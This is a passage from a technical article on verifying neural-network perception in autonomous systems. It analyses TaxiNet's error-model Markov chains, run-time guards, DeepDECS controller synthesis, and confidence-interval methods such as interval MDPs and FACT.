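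The starting position also makes a large difference. These are the chances that an aircraft breaks either limit within two steps if it starts pointing straight ahead.

| Starting strip | Failure within two steps |
|---|---|
| Far left | 0.188 |
| Left | 0.053 |
| Centre | 0.010 |
| Right | 0.024 |
| Far right | 0.117 |

For an aircraft at the far left, running off the left side accounts for only 0.010 of the 0.188 failure probability. The rest comes from steering back, a risk that the position table alone does not reveal. The controller usually turns the aircraft right, as it should, but the aircraft then points right, which is the heading TaxiNet estimates least accurately. With probability 0.247, it turns right again and exceeds the heading limit.

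### What a developer can learn from the model

The model is most useful for comparing possible improvements. Suppose the developers could retrain TaxiNet to classify right headings as well as it classifies left ones, with the errors mirrored. It would then classify about 870 more test images correctly, which would raise heading accuracy from 70% to 78% and lower the two-step failure probability from 0.0098 to about 0.00002. Suppose they instead corrected the same number of straight-heading images that TaxiNet misclassifies as left. Accuracy would rise by the same amount, but the failure probability would fall only to 0.006. A developer who compared the two changes by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the first, even though it removes nearly all of the early failures.

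Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing, whose system was at an early stage, cared more about the analysis's trends than its exact probabilities. They describe the result as an "average-case" analysis and recommend it for checking whether the system at least behaves safely on average.

That description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's use of "conservative abstraction" for the error model. Neither the observed frequencies nor the rules for the aircraft's motion make the model conservative in the sense defined earlier.

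### How the motion rules affect the numbers

Taken literally, the model predicts that nearly half of all runs fail within 29 steps, which is roughly 230 metres, or 47 seconds at a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second. The model contains no speed, so this conversion takes each step to be about 8 metres, the distance an aircraft rolls to cross a strip 3.2 metres wide when it points 23 degrees off the line, the middle of the "left" and "right" classes. TaxiNet may have been that bad for this purpose, but the motion rules are crude enough to account for much of the failure rate, and they could also hide risk.

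The model moves the aircraft equally far sideways for every heading in a class. An aircraft at 12 degrees drifts sideways about a third as fast as one at 35 degrees, but the model classes both headings as "right" and moves the aircraft exactly one strip per step. It therefore overstates the drift at 12 degrees and may understate it at 35 degrees.

How the model treats turns matters just as much. An aircraft that turns away from the line changes its heading and moves one strip over in the same step, whereas an aircraft that turns back changes only its heading. If turning away also changed only the heading, the aircraft would need at least four steps to leave the taxiway, and the three-step probability in the table would drop from 0.009 to zero. Neither version is obviously right, because whether an aircraft changes strips during a turn depends on its speed, the length of a step and its position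 within the strip, none of which the model includes.

Engineers could handle such doubts by allowing both outcomes in a Markov decision process and reporting the worst case, as described earlier. The published model instead includes only one outcome in each case. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it a simple discrete model and planned to divide the states more finely in later work.

A controller with only three actions also exaggerates the effect of each misreading. Studies of taxiing often use a proportional controller, which steers harder the larger the reported error is. *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a toolbox for verifying neural networks by sampling, uses the rule

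$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta,$$

where $p$ is the reported position in metres, $\theta$ the reported heading in degrees and $\phi$ the steering angle. With this controller, a position error of 1.2 metres changes the steering angle by 0.9 degrees. In the three-action model, the same error either changes nothing or sends the aircraft into the next strip. The small but frequent errors that a proportional controller might smooth out become rare and violent ones, and it is hard to say in advance which of the two does more harm over a long run.

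### The missing comparison with actual taxiing

The most direct check would be to let TaxiNet steer an aircraft, in a simulator or on a taxiway, and count the failures. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not do this in the 2023 study, but they list validation through simulations (hardware simulations, in the preprint) as future work. Their results show that the calculation is feasible and fast and can help developers identify the errors that matter, but not that 0.467, or any other number in the table, is close to how often the aircraft would fail.

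Later studies of taxiing do not appear to have filled the gap. The test in *SAVER* is the closest in form, since it runs a taxiing network in a closed loop. A Cessna 208B starts 5 metres from the centre line with a heading error of 10 degrees and taxis for 100 metres, while random noise disturbs every pixel of the downsampled image that the network receives. The toolbox could not establish a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft ends up within 1 metre of the line. This result concerns that network under that kind of noise, and it neither supports nor contradicts the Markov chain because the controller and the definition of success are different.

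Akinwande and colleagues also use taxiing as a case study, but only to measure how closely their generated images match held-out ones. They run their closed-loop verification on emergency braking.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) used TinyTaxiNet because the researchers could not get permission to use TaxiNet. TinyTaxiNet, which they connected to the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, has fewer layers and takes smaller images. It was the only open-source network trained for this task that the researchers knew of. Without access to TaxiNet, outsiders can check the arithmetic of the 2023 model but not its predictions for that network.

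A team could test the method by counting TinyTaxiNet's errors on labelled simulator images, building the Markov chain from the counts, and comparing the chain's prediction with how often the same network fails when it steers in the same simulator. The test would need few runs because the failure rates are so high. If the chain gave a failure probability of 0.156 over nine steps, a thousand simulated runs would measure the actual rate to within about 2.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A mismatch could come from the motion rules, or from the assumption that the two reports are independent or that successive errors are. The team could narrow down the cause by replacing the network in the simulator with random draws from the error table. Any mismatch that remained would come from the motion rules or the division into classes, and the part that disappeared would come from the error model.

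## Adding run-time checks and designing controllers with the error model

Developers can make the loop safer without retraining the network, by having the system ignore readings that look unreliable. A *run-time guard* checks each image, or the network's response to it, before the controller acts. Developers can include a guard in the error model to see how much safety it adds.

### How a guard enters the model

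Păsăreanu and colleagues add three things to the taxiing model. The first is the probability $\beta$ that an image passes the check, estimated as the share of test images that pass. The second is a new error table that counts only those images:

$$\alpha^{\text{pass}}(s, \hat s) = \Pr_{\text{img} \sim c(s)}\,[\,p(\text{img}) = \hat s \mid \text{img passes the check}\,].$$

The last is a rule for images that fail. The system takes another image and tries again, and after $M$ failures in a row it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The published code sets $M$ to 10.

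The original error model is a weighted average of the readings that pass and those that fail. If $\beta_s$ is the pass probability in state $s$, then

$$\alpha(s, \hat s) = \beta_s\,\alpha^{\text{pass}}(s, \hat s) + (1 - \beta_s)\,\alpha^{\text{fail}}(s, \hat s).$$

A guard helps when the rejected readings are worse than the accepted ones and the retry produces something better.

### Rules over TaxiNet's neurons

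Ready-made checks did not suit TaxiNet, partly because it is a regression network and partly because Boeing had not shared the training data. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead looked for patterns inside the network that accompany large errors. They used Prophecy, a tool that records the values of the neurons in TaxiNet's three dense layers for each image and fits a decision tree to separate good estimates from bad ones. An estimate is bad if it is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees.

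Each branch of the tree gives a rule. One rule sets eight limits on the values of seven neurons. Of the 5,554 images used to find the rules, 755 satisfied it, and TaxiNet's estimate was bad for all of them. The system can test such a rule while the network processes the image, so the check takes little time, but it requires access to the network's internals.

The 5,554 test images were separate from the 11,108 used to estimate the error model. Every rule is perfect on the images that produced it, so testing the guard on those images would have overstated its performance. The paper does not describe how Boeing divided the images, so the separation may be incomplete. If both sets contain frames from the same taxi runs, the guard was tested on images very similar to those that produced its rules.

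On the 11,108 images, the guard passes 9,125 and rejects 1,983, so $\beta$ is 0.821.

| | All images | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Heading accuracy | 69.99% | 76% |
| Position accuracy | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Right heading reported as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |

(The new position table adds up to 9,094 images, 31 short of the total, and the 65.78% comes from that smaller number.)

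The averages imply that TaxiNet's estimates for the rejected images were off by an average of 14.6 degrees and 1.7 metres, so the guard does catch bad estimates. It also misses many, since even among images that pass, the average errors exceed the limits of 5 degrees and 1 metre that define a bad estimate. The guard catches 1,143 of the 3,333 heading misclassifications, about a third, and also discards 840 images whose heading class was correct. In the right strip, position accuracy falls from 66% to 63%. The rules react to a large error in either quantity, so they can discard a good position estimate along with a bad heading estimate.

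### What the guard does to the failure probability

The values in brackets are for the guarded model, computed with the same recursion and shown next to the unguarded values. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

| Actions | Leaves the taxiway | Breaks the heading limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0 with guard) | 0.010 (0.004) | 0.010 (0.004) |
| 3 | 0.009 (0.004) | 0.017 (0.008) | 0.026 (0.012) |
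| 9 | 0.071 (0.041) | 0.086 (0.040) | 0.156 (0.081) |

After 29 actions, the probability of breaking either limit is about 0.27, compared with 0.47 without the guard.

The guard improves accuracy only modestly but roughly halves the failure probability, because it removes many of the errors that lead to early failures. It rejects 135 of the 211 reports that mistake a right heading for a left one. This mistake causes most double right turns, which in turn cause most early failures. With the guard, the chance of a second right turn falls from 0.037 to 0.018. Nobody designed the rules to target this error, so another guard with the same effect on accuracy could easily have improved safety less.

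Rejecting an image also takes no time in the model, because the step counter does not advance and the aircraft does not move during a retry. The only drawback of discarding a good image is the small chance of ten rejections in a row.

### Ten rejections in a row

The model draws each new image independently, so the probability of ten consecutive rejections is

$$0.179^{10} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

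or about 3 in 100 million. Over a run of 29 actions this adds up to just under one in a million, and Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the abort probability as being of that order. They take the small number as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images taken from nearly the same position are not. At 30 frames per second, ten frames span about a third of a second, in which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves less than 2 metres. If a dirty lens or a patch of glare caused the first rejection, it will probably still be there in the tenth frame. TaxiNet always responds to the same image in the same way, so a retry can succeed only if the new image differs from the old one in a way that changes whether the rules reject it.

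The estimate can be far too low when the pass rate varies with conditions. Suppose one run in ten takes place at dusk, when the guard passes 20% of images, and that it passes 89% at other times. The overall pass rate is still 82.1%, but at dusk ten independent readings all fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 0.107. The chance of aborting at the first reading, averaged over all runs, is therefore about 1.1%, some 300,000 times the published model's figure. This example still treats readings as independent within each condition. In the extreme case, where one lasting cause is behind every rejection, the probability of aborting there is 0.179.

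Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate $\beta_s$ for each state would be more precise, but this would change little here. The pass rate varies from 79% for straight headings to 95% for left ones, and even at the lowest rate, ten failures in a row have a probability of only 2 in 10 million. The more important variation comes from causes outside the aircraft's state, which the model leaves out. Watson and colleagues estimate a separate error model for each environment condition, so their approach could include this variation by giving each condition its own pass probability.

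Dependence between readings can also undo the improvement in safety. Suppose glare causes a rejection and the next image, with slightly less glare, just passes. The model assigns it the error rates of an average passing image, although it may be nearly as unreliable as the rejected one. If every image accepted after a retry were as error-prone as the images the guard rejects, the weighted average above would equal the original error table, and the guard would not reduce errors at all. The guarded figures therefore assume that images accepted after a retry are, on average, as reliable as other accepted images.

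Engineers can check this assumption by measuring how often one rejection follows another in recorded video. The video needs no labels because the guard uses only neuron values. If the rejections were independent, the guard would reject about 18% of the images that follow a rejected one. A much higher percentage would mean that the pilot should expect to take over far more often than once in a million runs. The model does not cover how safe the aircraft is after the pilot takes over.

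### Letting the controller use the result of the check

A controller can also use a doubtful reading instead of discarding it. For example, a robot might wait after a doubtful "clear" and continue after a confident one. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that keeps every reading and designs a controller to act on both the network's output and the result of the checks.

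The engineer starts with a Markov chain for a system that perceives its surroundings perfectly, leaving the controller's decisions as unknown parameters. With $n$ pass-or-fail checks, there are $2^n$ possible combinations of results, each of which defines a class of trust. DeepDECS makes a confusion matrix $C_v$ for each combination $v$. If $n_k$ is the number of test inputs whose true class is $k$, the probability of report $k'$ together with check results $v$ is

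$$p_{kk'v} = \frac{C_v[k, k']}{n_k}.$$

A software tool inserts these probabilities into the Markov chain, and a search then tries different values for the controller's parameters. PRISM computes how well the system meets its requirements with each set of values. The output is a *Pareto front*, the set of controllers for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

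The study uses two run-time checks. The first passes an input if the network's confidence is at least 0.8 after calibration, which brings its confidence scores closer to its real accuracy. The second passes an input if a mathematical bound proves that no perturbation smaller than 0.05 would change the predicted class.

### A robot deciding whether to wait

In the first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints. At each waypoint, another moving agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts whether they will collide, and the controller either continues or waits 5 seconds and looks again. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9, and the search balances this probability against travel time.

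The counts for the confidence check show why trust is useful.

| True situation | Report | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Collision | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| Collision course | Clear | 180 | 353 |
| Clear path | Collision | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| Clear path | Clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |

When the path is clear, the network is right 95% of the time if it is confident and 50% of the time if it isn't. (These counts add up to 49,000 inputs, although the paper elsewhere describes the test set as a fifth of 20,000.)

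Calinescu and colleagues plot the resulting controllers without listing them, but the model is small enough to solve by hand. Let $w_1$ be the probability that the robot waits when it is on a collision course, and $w_2$ the probability that it waits when it is not. Each look ends in a collision with probability $0.2(1-w_1)$ and in another look with probability $0.2w_1 + 0.6w_2$, so

$$\Pr[\text{collision}] = \frac{0.2\,(1 - w_1)}{1 - 0.2\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_2}.$$

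The journey takes 9.95 seconds, plus 5 seconds for each wait and 2.57 seconds for a collision. Together with the counts above, these times give the following results for one leg.

| When the robot waits | No collision | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.800 | 10.5 s |
| After every "collision" | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
| After every "collision" and every unconfident "clear" | 0.988 | 14.0 s |
| After every "collision" and a random 83% of "clear" reports | 0.988 | 22.6 s |

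(The calculation follows the paper's description. The printed PRISM listing starts the robot in the "collision course" state, so, taken literally, it would count a robot that meets nobody as having collided.)

The last two controllers are equally safe, but the one that uses the confidence check is 8.6 seconds faster. Without the check, the robot cannot separate reliable "clear" results from doubtful ones, so it has to treat them all with the same caution.

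Calinescu and colleagues varied the controller's waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 candidates for one check. The searches took less than an hour on a laptop. Either check produced a clearly better Pareto front than no check. The robustness check did slightly better than the other, and using both improved the front a little more. They also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. Only two of these met the 0.9 requirement, and their predicted performance differed from the results of the model with perception errors.

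Like TaxiNet's retries, the robot's wait-and-look-again rule relies on each attempt being independent of the last. After each wait, the model draws a new situation and a new perception error. If the network persistently misreads a parked forklift as a threat, the real robot could wait beside it indefinitely, even though the modelled robot would soon move on.

### Alerting an inattentive driver

In the other case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movement, heart rate and other data recorded in a driving-simulator study. The controller can use any of eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The search tries to minimise both the risk and the nuisance to the driver accumulated over a 45-minute trip. On scales defined for the model, risk must not exceed 100 and nuisance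 must not exceed 6,000.

There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so Calinescu and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, which ran for five hours on five processors. This time the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check, and using both was barely better than using the confidence check alone. None of the controllers designed for a perfect network met both limits.

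The confidence check takes 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, and both checks together take up to 110 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for a system with 30 seconds to notice an unavailable driver, but it is longer than three frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

### How far the designed controllers can be trusted

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the new result. Even a check that is reliably wrong helps, since the controller can do the opposite of what it suggests. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities and checks that take no time. In practice, each new check splits the same test data among twice as many tables. The row for the most dangerous error in the robot's table, a confident "clear" on a collision course, is already based on 180 inputs.

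The search makes errors in these estimates more harmful. A controller can look good partly because the test set happened to contain few dangerous errors in some trust class, and the search will tend to choose it over one that is really better. This risk grows as the search compares more candidates. Engineers could guard against it by re-estimating the chosen controller's failure probability on fresh data, but DeepDECS as published uses one test set for both the design and the guarantee, and calculates no confidence intervals.

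The case studies also do little to test camera-based perception. The robot's network takes five numbers, such as the other agent's speed and relative position, and the driver's network takes physiological and vehicle data. The reported trade-offs are PRISM's results for the Markov chains, so they show that DeepDECS finds better controllers for the model, but not how those controllers would perform in a vehicle that steers by camera.

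Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the test data represent the conditions of use. Their example is an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses this limitation with a self-adaptive version, SADeepDECS, which updates the network during operation, measures the new network's uncertainty and uses the results to design a new controller.

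*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) starts with an automated search for simulated runs in which the system fails, rather than with error frequencies. The method uses those runs to build a simple model of the perception errors, designs a controller that tolerates them, and repeats the search against the new controller. In simulated lane keeping and automatic braking, this produced controllers that stayed safe despite perception failures. The method focuses on the errors that cause accidents, which may be rare in an ordinary test set. But it does not estimate the probability of failure, and Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples cannot guarantee that none remain.

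## Accounting for limited data with probability intervals

The failure probabilities so far treat the entries of the error table as the network's true error rates. PRISM solves the resulting model exactly, but its output does not show that one row of the table was estimated from ten times as many images as another. The failure probabilities can therefore look much more certain than the data justify.

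For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Two rows of TaxiNet's position table show how much this margin can vary.

| True position | Images | Correct reports | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 101 | 0.254 | ±0.043 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 3,440 | 0.842 | ±0.011 |

Boeing would need about 7,300 far-left images to bring the margin in that row down to 0.01.

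A wide margin on a row affects the result only if the closed loop can reach the state that row describes. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line, the two-step failure probability of 0.0098 does not depend on the far-left row, because the aircraft cannot get that far out before its second action. It depends mostly on how often TaxiNet reports a right heading as left. The margin on that rate is 0.014, which alone makes the two-step failure probability uncertain by 0.0012 in either direction, or about 13%.

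### Clopper-Pearson intervals

The approximate margin fails for rare errors, which are often the ones that matter for safety. If an error never occurs in the sample, $\hat p$ is 0, so the formula gives a margin of 0 no matter how few images were sampled.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Suppose the network gave a certain report for $k$ of $n$ images, and the engineer accepts a probability $\delta$ that the interval misses the true rate. The upper limit is the highest rate at which $k$ or fewer such reports would still have a probability of $\delta/2$. The lower limit is the lowest rate at which $k$ or more would have that probability. In terms of the beta distribution, with $B_q(a,b)$ for its $q$-quantile, the interval is

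$$\big[\,B_{\delta/2}(k,\;n-k+1),\;\; B_{1-\delta/2}(k+1,\;n-k)\,\big],$$

except that the lower limit is 0 when $k=0$ and the upper limit is 1 when $k=n$. At 95% confidence, the rate of correct reports lies between 0.21 and 0.30 at the far left and between 0.83 and 0.85 at the centre.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) lists this interval among the sound methods, meaning that it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is. In *What Are the Odds?*, a survey of such methods for Markov models, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out that many textbook intervals achieve this only on average over all possible rates. They add that the sound interval's nickname, "exact", is a little misleading because its coverage is often higher than requested.

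Earlier verification tools mostly used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ does not depend on the observed error rate. For an error that never occurred in 2,101 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.030 on the error rate, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.0018, so an engineer using Hoeffding's inequality would have to allow for an error rate 17 times as high.

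Near-duplicate frames make all these intervals too narrow. If the 398 far-left images came in groups of ten nearly identical frames, the margin would be about 0.135 instead of 0.043. Each interval also describes the average rate over all images in a class, so variation within the class needs a further allowance.

### Sharing the allowed error among the estimates

A closed-loop guarantee requires every interval in the model to contain the true probability. TaxiNet's two tables contain 34 probabilities. If each had its own 95% interval, the chance that all 34 intervals were correct could be as low as 17%, even if their errors were independent.

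The standard remedy is to use the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the whole model can therefore allow each interval a miss probability of $0.05/34$, or about 0.15%. The bound holds even when the misses are related, as they are here, since the entries in a row must add up to 1 and so their errors are linked.

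This makes each interval only about 60% wider, because the factor of 1.96 in the approximate margin rises to 3.18. For the joint table with 225 entries, the factor would be 3.69. The more serious problem with a larger table is that it spreads the same images over more rows.

Cleaveland and colleagues divide the allowed error by the number of states. Their network outputs only whether it detects an obstacle, so each state has one probability to estimate.

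The algorithm in Peper and colleagues' paper divides the allowed error only among the possible reports in a single state. One of their examples, a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, has 1,073 discrete states. With an allowed error of 5%, the algorithm gives 95% confidence for each state separately, so on average as many as 54 states could have an interval that misses the true probability. Their definition of a statistically sound model requires all the intervals to hold at the same time. Dividing the allowed error by the number of states as well would fix this, but the intervals would again be roughly 60% wider.

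Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend two ways to narrow the intervals without lowering the overall confidence. If a row has only two possible reports, one interval is enough, because the two probabilities sum to one. If rows come from independent samples, their confidence levels can be multiplied instead of using the union bound. For TaxiNet's eight rows, the second method would raise the error probability allowed per row only from 0.625% to 0.64%. It would also be invalid, because the position and heading tables count the same images.

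The allowed error also has to cover repeated analyses. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers who find the final interval too wide can tighten it by adding data, using the confusion matrices to decide what to collect. This is sensible, but a team that recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after each new batch, and stops when it likes the result, no longer has 95% confidence. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that if such an interval keeps being recomputed as data arrive, it will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. They find this mistake in most earlier work that alternates between sampling and model checking.

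A team that plans at most five rounds can allow a 1% error in each, which makes TaxiNet's intervals another 14% wider. Kueffner and colleagues instead use *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid together no matter how often the team checks them. Their tool needed, on average, 50 times fewer samples than the previous best one. They tested it on models it could sample on demand, but each new TaxiNet sample requires a labelled photograph.

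### From intervals to an interval MDP

Replacing each number in the error model with its interval gives an interval MDP. The controller and the aircraft's motion stay the same, so each report still leads to the same action and next state. The model now represents every error table that fits within the intervals and whose rows add up to 1. The model checker computes the highest failure probability that any of these tables can produce. If the intervals contain the true rates and the rest of the model is right, the true failure probability cannot exceed this value.

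An interval MDP lets this search pick a different distribution at every state and every step, which is more freedom than a real network has. For example, when an aircraft is centred and pointing straight, a wrong heading report of "left" makes it turn right if TaxiNet reports the position correctly, but does no harm if TaxiNet also misreports the position as right. The search therefore uses a rate of 0.322 for this heading error in the first case and 0.287 in the second, although the table has a single estimate of 0.304 for both.

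This makes the bound somewhat pessimistic, but it also means the bound still holds if the network's error rates drift within their intervals during a run.

### Interval value iteration on one row

The computation is the backward recursion from the taxiing example with a maximum added:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p}\; \sum_{y} p(y)\, V_k\big(f(s,\pi(y))\big),$$

where $p$ ranges over all distributions with $\ell_y \le p(y) \le u_y$ for every report $y$. The literature also calls this robust value iteration. The maximum looks like an optimisation problem for every state and step, but a simple rule solves it. Give every report its lower limit. Then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the report that leads to the worst next state, and move on to the next worst whenever a report reaches its upper limit. No other permitted distribution can do more harm, because any change would move probability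 from a worse outcome to a better one.

The published taxiing code samples the position report before the heading report, so each row can be treated separately. Suppose the aircraft is in the right strip and points right, TaxiNet has just reported the position as centre, and the aircraft has two actions left. The outcome then depends on the heading report. The ranges below are Clopper-Pearson intervals with the 5% shared among all 34 probabilities.

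| Heading report | Result of the action | Failure probability afterwards | Estimated rate | Permitted range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Breaks the heading limit | 1 | 0.107 | 0.086 to 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Straight | Far-right strip, pointing right | 0.247 | 0.377 | 0.343 to 0.413 | 0.389 |
| Right | Right strip, pointing straight | 0 | 0.516 | 0.480 to 0.552 | 0.480 |

The 0.247 comes from the previous round of the recursion. The lower limits add up to 0.909, which leaves 0.091 to hand out. "Left" is the worst report and takes 0.045 before it reaches its limit of 0.131. The other 0.046 goes to "straight", and "right" gets nothing beyond its minimum. The failure probability is then

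$$0.131 \times 1 + 0.389 \times 0.247 + 0.480 \times 0 = 0.227.$$

The estimated rates give 0.181. Setting both harmful reports to their upper limits would give more than 0.227, but would leave only 0.456 for "right", which is below the permitted minimum.

The same rule gives the best case when it starts with the least harmful report. Carrying the worst-case calculation back to an aircraft on the centre line raises the two-step failure probability from 0.0098 to about 0.015. The engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the aircraft breaks the heading limit within two steps in at most 1.5% of runs, provided that the images are independent and representative and the rest of the model is right. The calculation still assumes that position and heading errors are independent. If they are not, the figure could shift by more than the statistical margin.

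Interval value iteration takes little more computation than the ordinary recursion, since each row needs only a sort and a few additions. Recent versions of PRISM support interval MDPs natively, including version 4.8.1, which Cleaveland and colleagues used.

### FACT's formula for the failure probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues instead used FACT, a model checker that computes a confidence interval for a property of a *parametric Markov chain*, in which variables stand for the unknown probabilities. Given the chain, the property, the allowed error and the observed counts, FACT first derives a formula for the property in terms of the unknown probabilities. It then computes intervals for those probabilities from the counts and searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula over these intervals.

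The three-state chain from the start shows how this works. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misreads the centre as the edge, and $q$ the probability that it misreads the edge as the centre. For an aircraft that starts at the centre, the probability of going off the taxiway within three steps is

$$pq\,(2-p),$$

and within four steps it is

$$pq\,(3 - 2p + p^2 - pq).$$

Suppose the engineers saw 100 errors in 1,000 centre images and 20 errors in 100 edge images. The 95% intervals are 0.082 to 0.120 for $p$ and 0.127 to 0.292 for $q$. The three-step failure probability, estimated at 0.038, then lies between 0.020 and 0.066. The union bound gives at least 90% confidence in that range.

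An advantage of this approach over the interval MDP is that $p$ has the same value wherever it appears, so the search cannot use different error rates at different steps. But the formula grows with every step. The unguarded taxiing model has 17 free parameters, even after Păsăreanu and colleagues removed every error they had not observed.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% for $N = 4$, which means three actions, or roughly 24 metres of taxiing at the step length assumed earlier. FACT could not handle larger $N$ within two hours, and the probability of leaving the taxiway was the hardest to compute. They present the intervals as graphs and report that these are tighter for the system with the run-time guard.

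The printed FACT code for the unguarded system swaps two counts, although the code for the guarded system has them in the right order. For an aircraft on the centre line, TaxiNet reported the position as left 40 times and as right 604 times. Swapping these counts makes a right turn from the centre line much more likely and raises the estimated two-step failure probability from 0.0098 to 0.0147, which is about as large a change as going from the estimate to the 95% upper bound of the interval MDP. If FACT ran the code as printed, its intervals for the unguarded system are built around the wrong values, and the comparison with the guarded system is also unreliable.

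FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. The chance that the guard rejects ten images in a row is of the order of one in a million, and the intervals for it did not consistently widen as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software FACT uses is the cause. They note that the intervals may still be valid but wider than necessary at the lower confidence levels.

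### Newer tools for longer runs

The growth of the formula is a general problem in parametric model checking. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports that the model checkers PRISM, Storm and EPMC all now support parametric models, but that the tools make different assumptions, which holds back their adoption. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (2021) belongs to a line of work that splits the model into fragments and analyses them separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered fPMC, a tool of this kind, but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

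A more recent method approximates the exact formula with a polynomial instead of computing it. PacPMA, the tool described by Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, picks random values for the unknown probabilities, solves each resulting model in the ordinary way, and fits the polynomial to the answers. With a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within a known margin $\lambda$ of the exact formula for all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible values. The tool's newest component searches for the best parameter values. On 2,997 benchmarks, it solved fewer than their earlier optimiser, but was usually faster on those both solved.

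The exception for a fraction $\varepsilon$ is awkward for safety because an upper bound on the failure probability has to hold at the worst combination of error rates, which often lies in a corner of the permitted region. With 17 parameters, the points within a tenth of each parameter's range from a given corner make up only $10^{-17}$ of the region. Random samples will almost certainly miss them, and the guarantee allows the polynomial to be wrong there. Chi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold for every set of values without a further verification step. They can also bound the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, but only if they know how fast the failure probability can change with the parameters.

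An interval MDP seems the better choice for the taxiing model because it bounds the worst case and can handle 29 actions. The bound could be too pessimistic over a long sequence of actions. Comparing it with FACT's results over the first three actions would show how much precision it loses, but Păsăreanu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### Errors that never appeared in the data

TaxiNet did not report a single one of the 2,101 left-pointing images as right. Păsăreanu and colleagues entered this error in the PRISM model with a probability of 0. The data support a weaker claim. If the true rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent images is $(1-u)^{2101}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

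$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/2101} \approx 0.0014,$$

so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.14%, or about one image in 700. Once the 5% has to cover all 34 probabilities, with an upper and a lower limit for each, the limit rises to 0.0034.

In the taxiing loop, this error can cause an aircraft to turn further left when it already points left. If such an aircraft is in the left strip, an error rate of 0.0014 raises its probability of breaking the heading limit on the next action from 0.000043 to about 0.0009. For an aircraft that starts at the centre, the two-step failure probability hardly changes.

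Eight of the 25 entries in the position table are also zeros, and some are based on far fewer images. TaxiNet never placed any of the 398 far-left images on the right side of the line, and the upper limit on the probability of this error is 0.0075. If TaxiNet made this error while the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the controller would usually turn left and steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The published model gives a probability of 0.008 that an aircraft in this position and heading leaves the taxiway on its next action. Raising the error probability from zero to its upper limit increases this to 0.013.

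The FACT analysis left out all of these unobserved errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that each should have its own parameter, with a count of zero, but adding these parameters made the computation far slower. For the heading limit at $N = 3$, FACT took 141 seconds with them and 6 seconds without them. With them, it produced no results for the other properties or for the guarded system. The researchers left the errors out because the two intervals they could compare differed very little. This is consistent with the small effect on the two-step figure for the same property and starting position, but it is weak evidence about leaving the taxiway, or about an aircraft that starts near the edge.

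The omission also defeats part of the method's purpose. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) explains that the technique behind FACT uses confidence intervals instead of estimates because rare transitions may be missing from the data.

Zeros are a smaller problem for interval MDPs. The definition that Cleaveland and colleagues use requires each interval to be exactly zero or have a lower limit above 0, because their model-checking algorithm requires the set of possible transitions to be fixed in advance. The Clopper-Pearson interval for an unobserved error starts at 0 but extends above it, so it meets neither condition. An engineer can give it a lower limit of, say, one in a billion, which makes practically no difference over a few dozen steps. The algorithm of Peper and colleagues, as printed, computes intervals only for reports that appear in the data,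 so it leaves the same gap as the FACT analysis.

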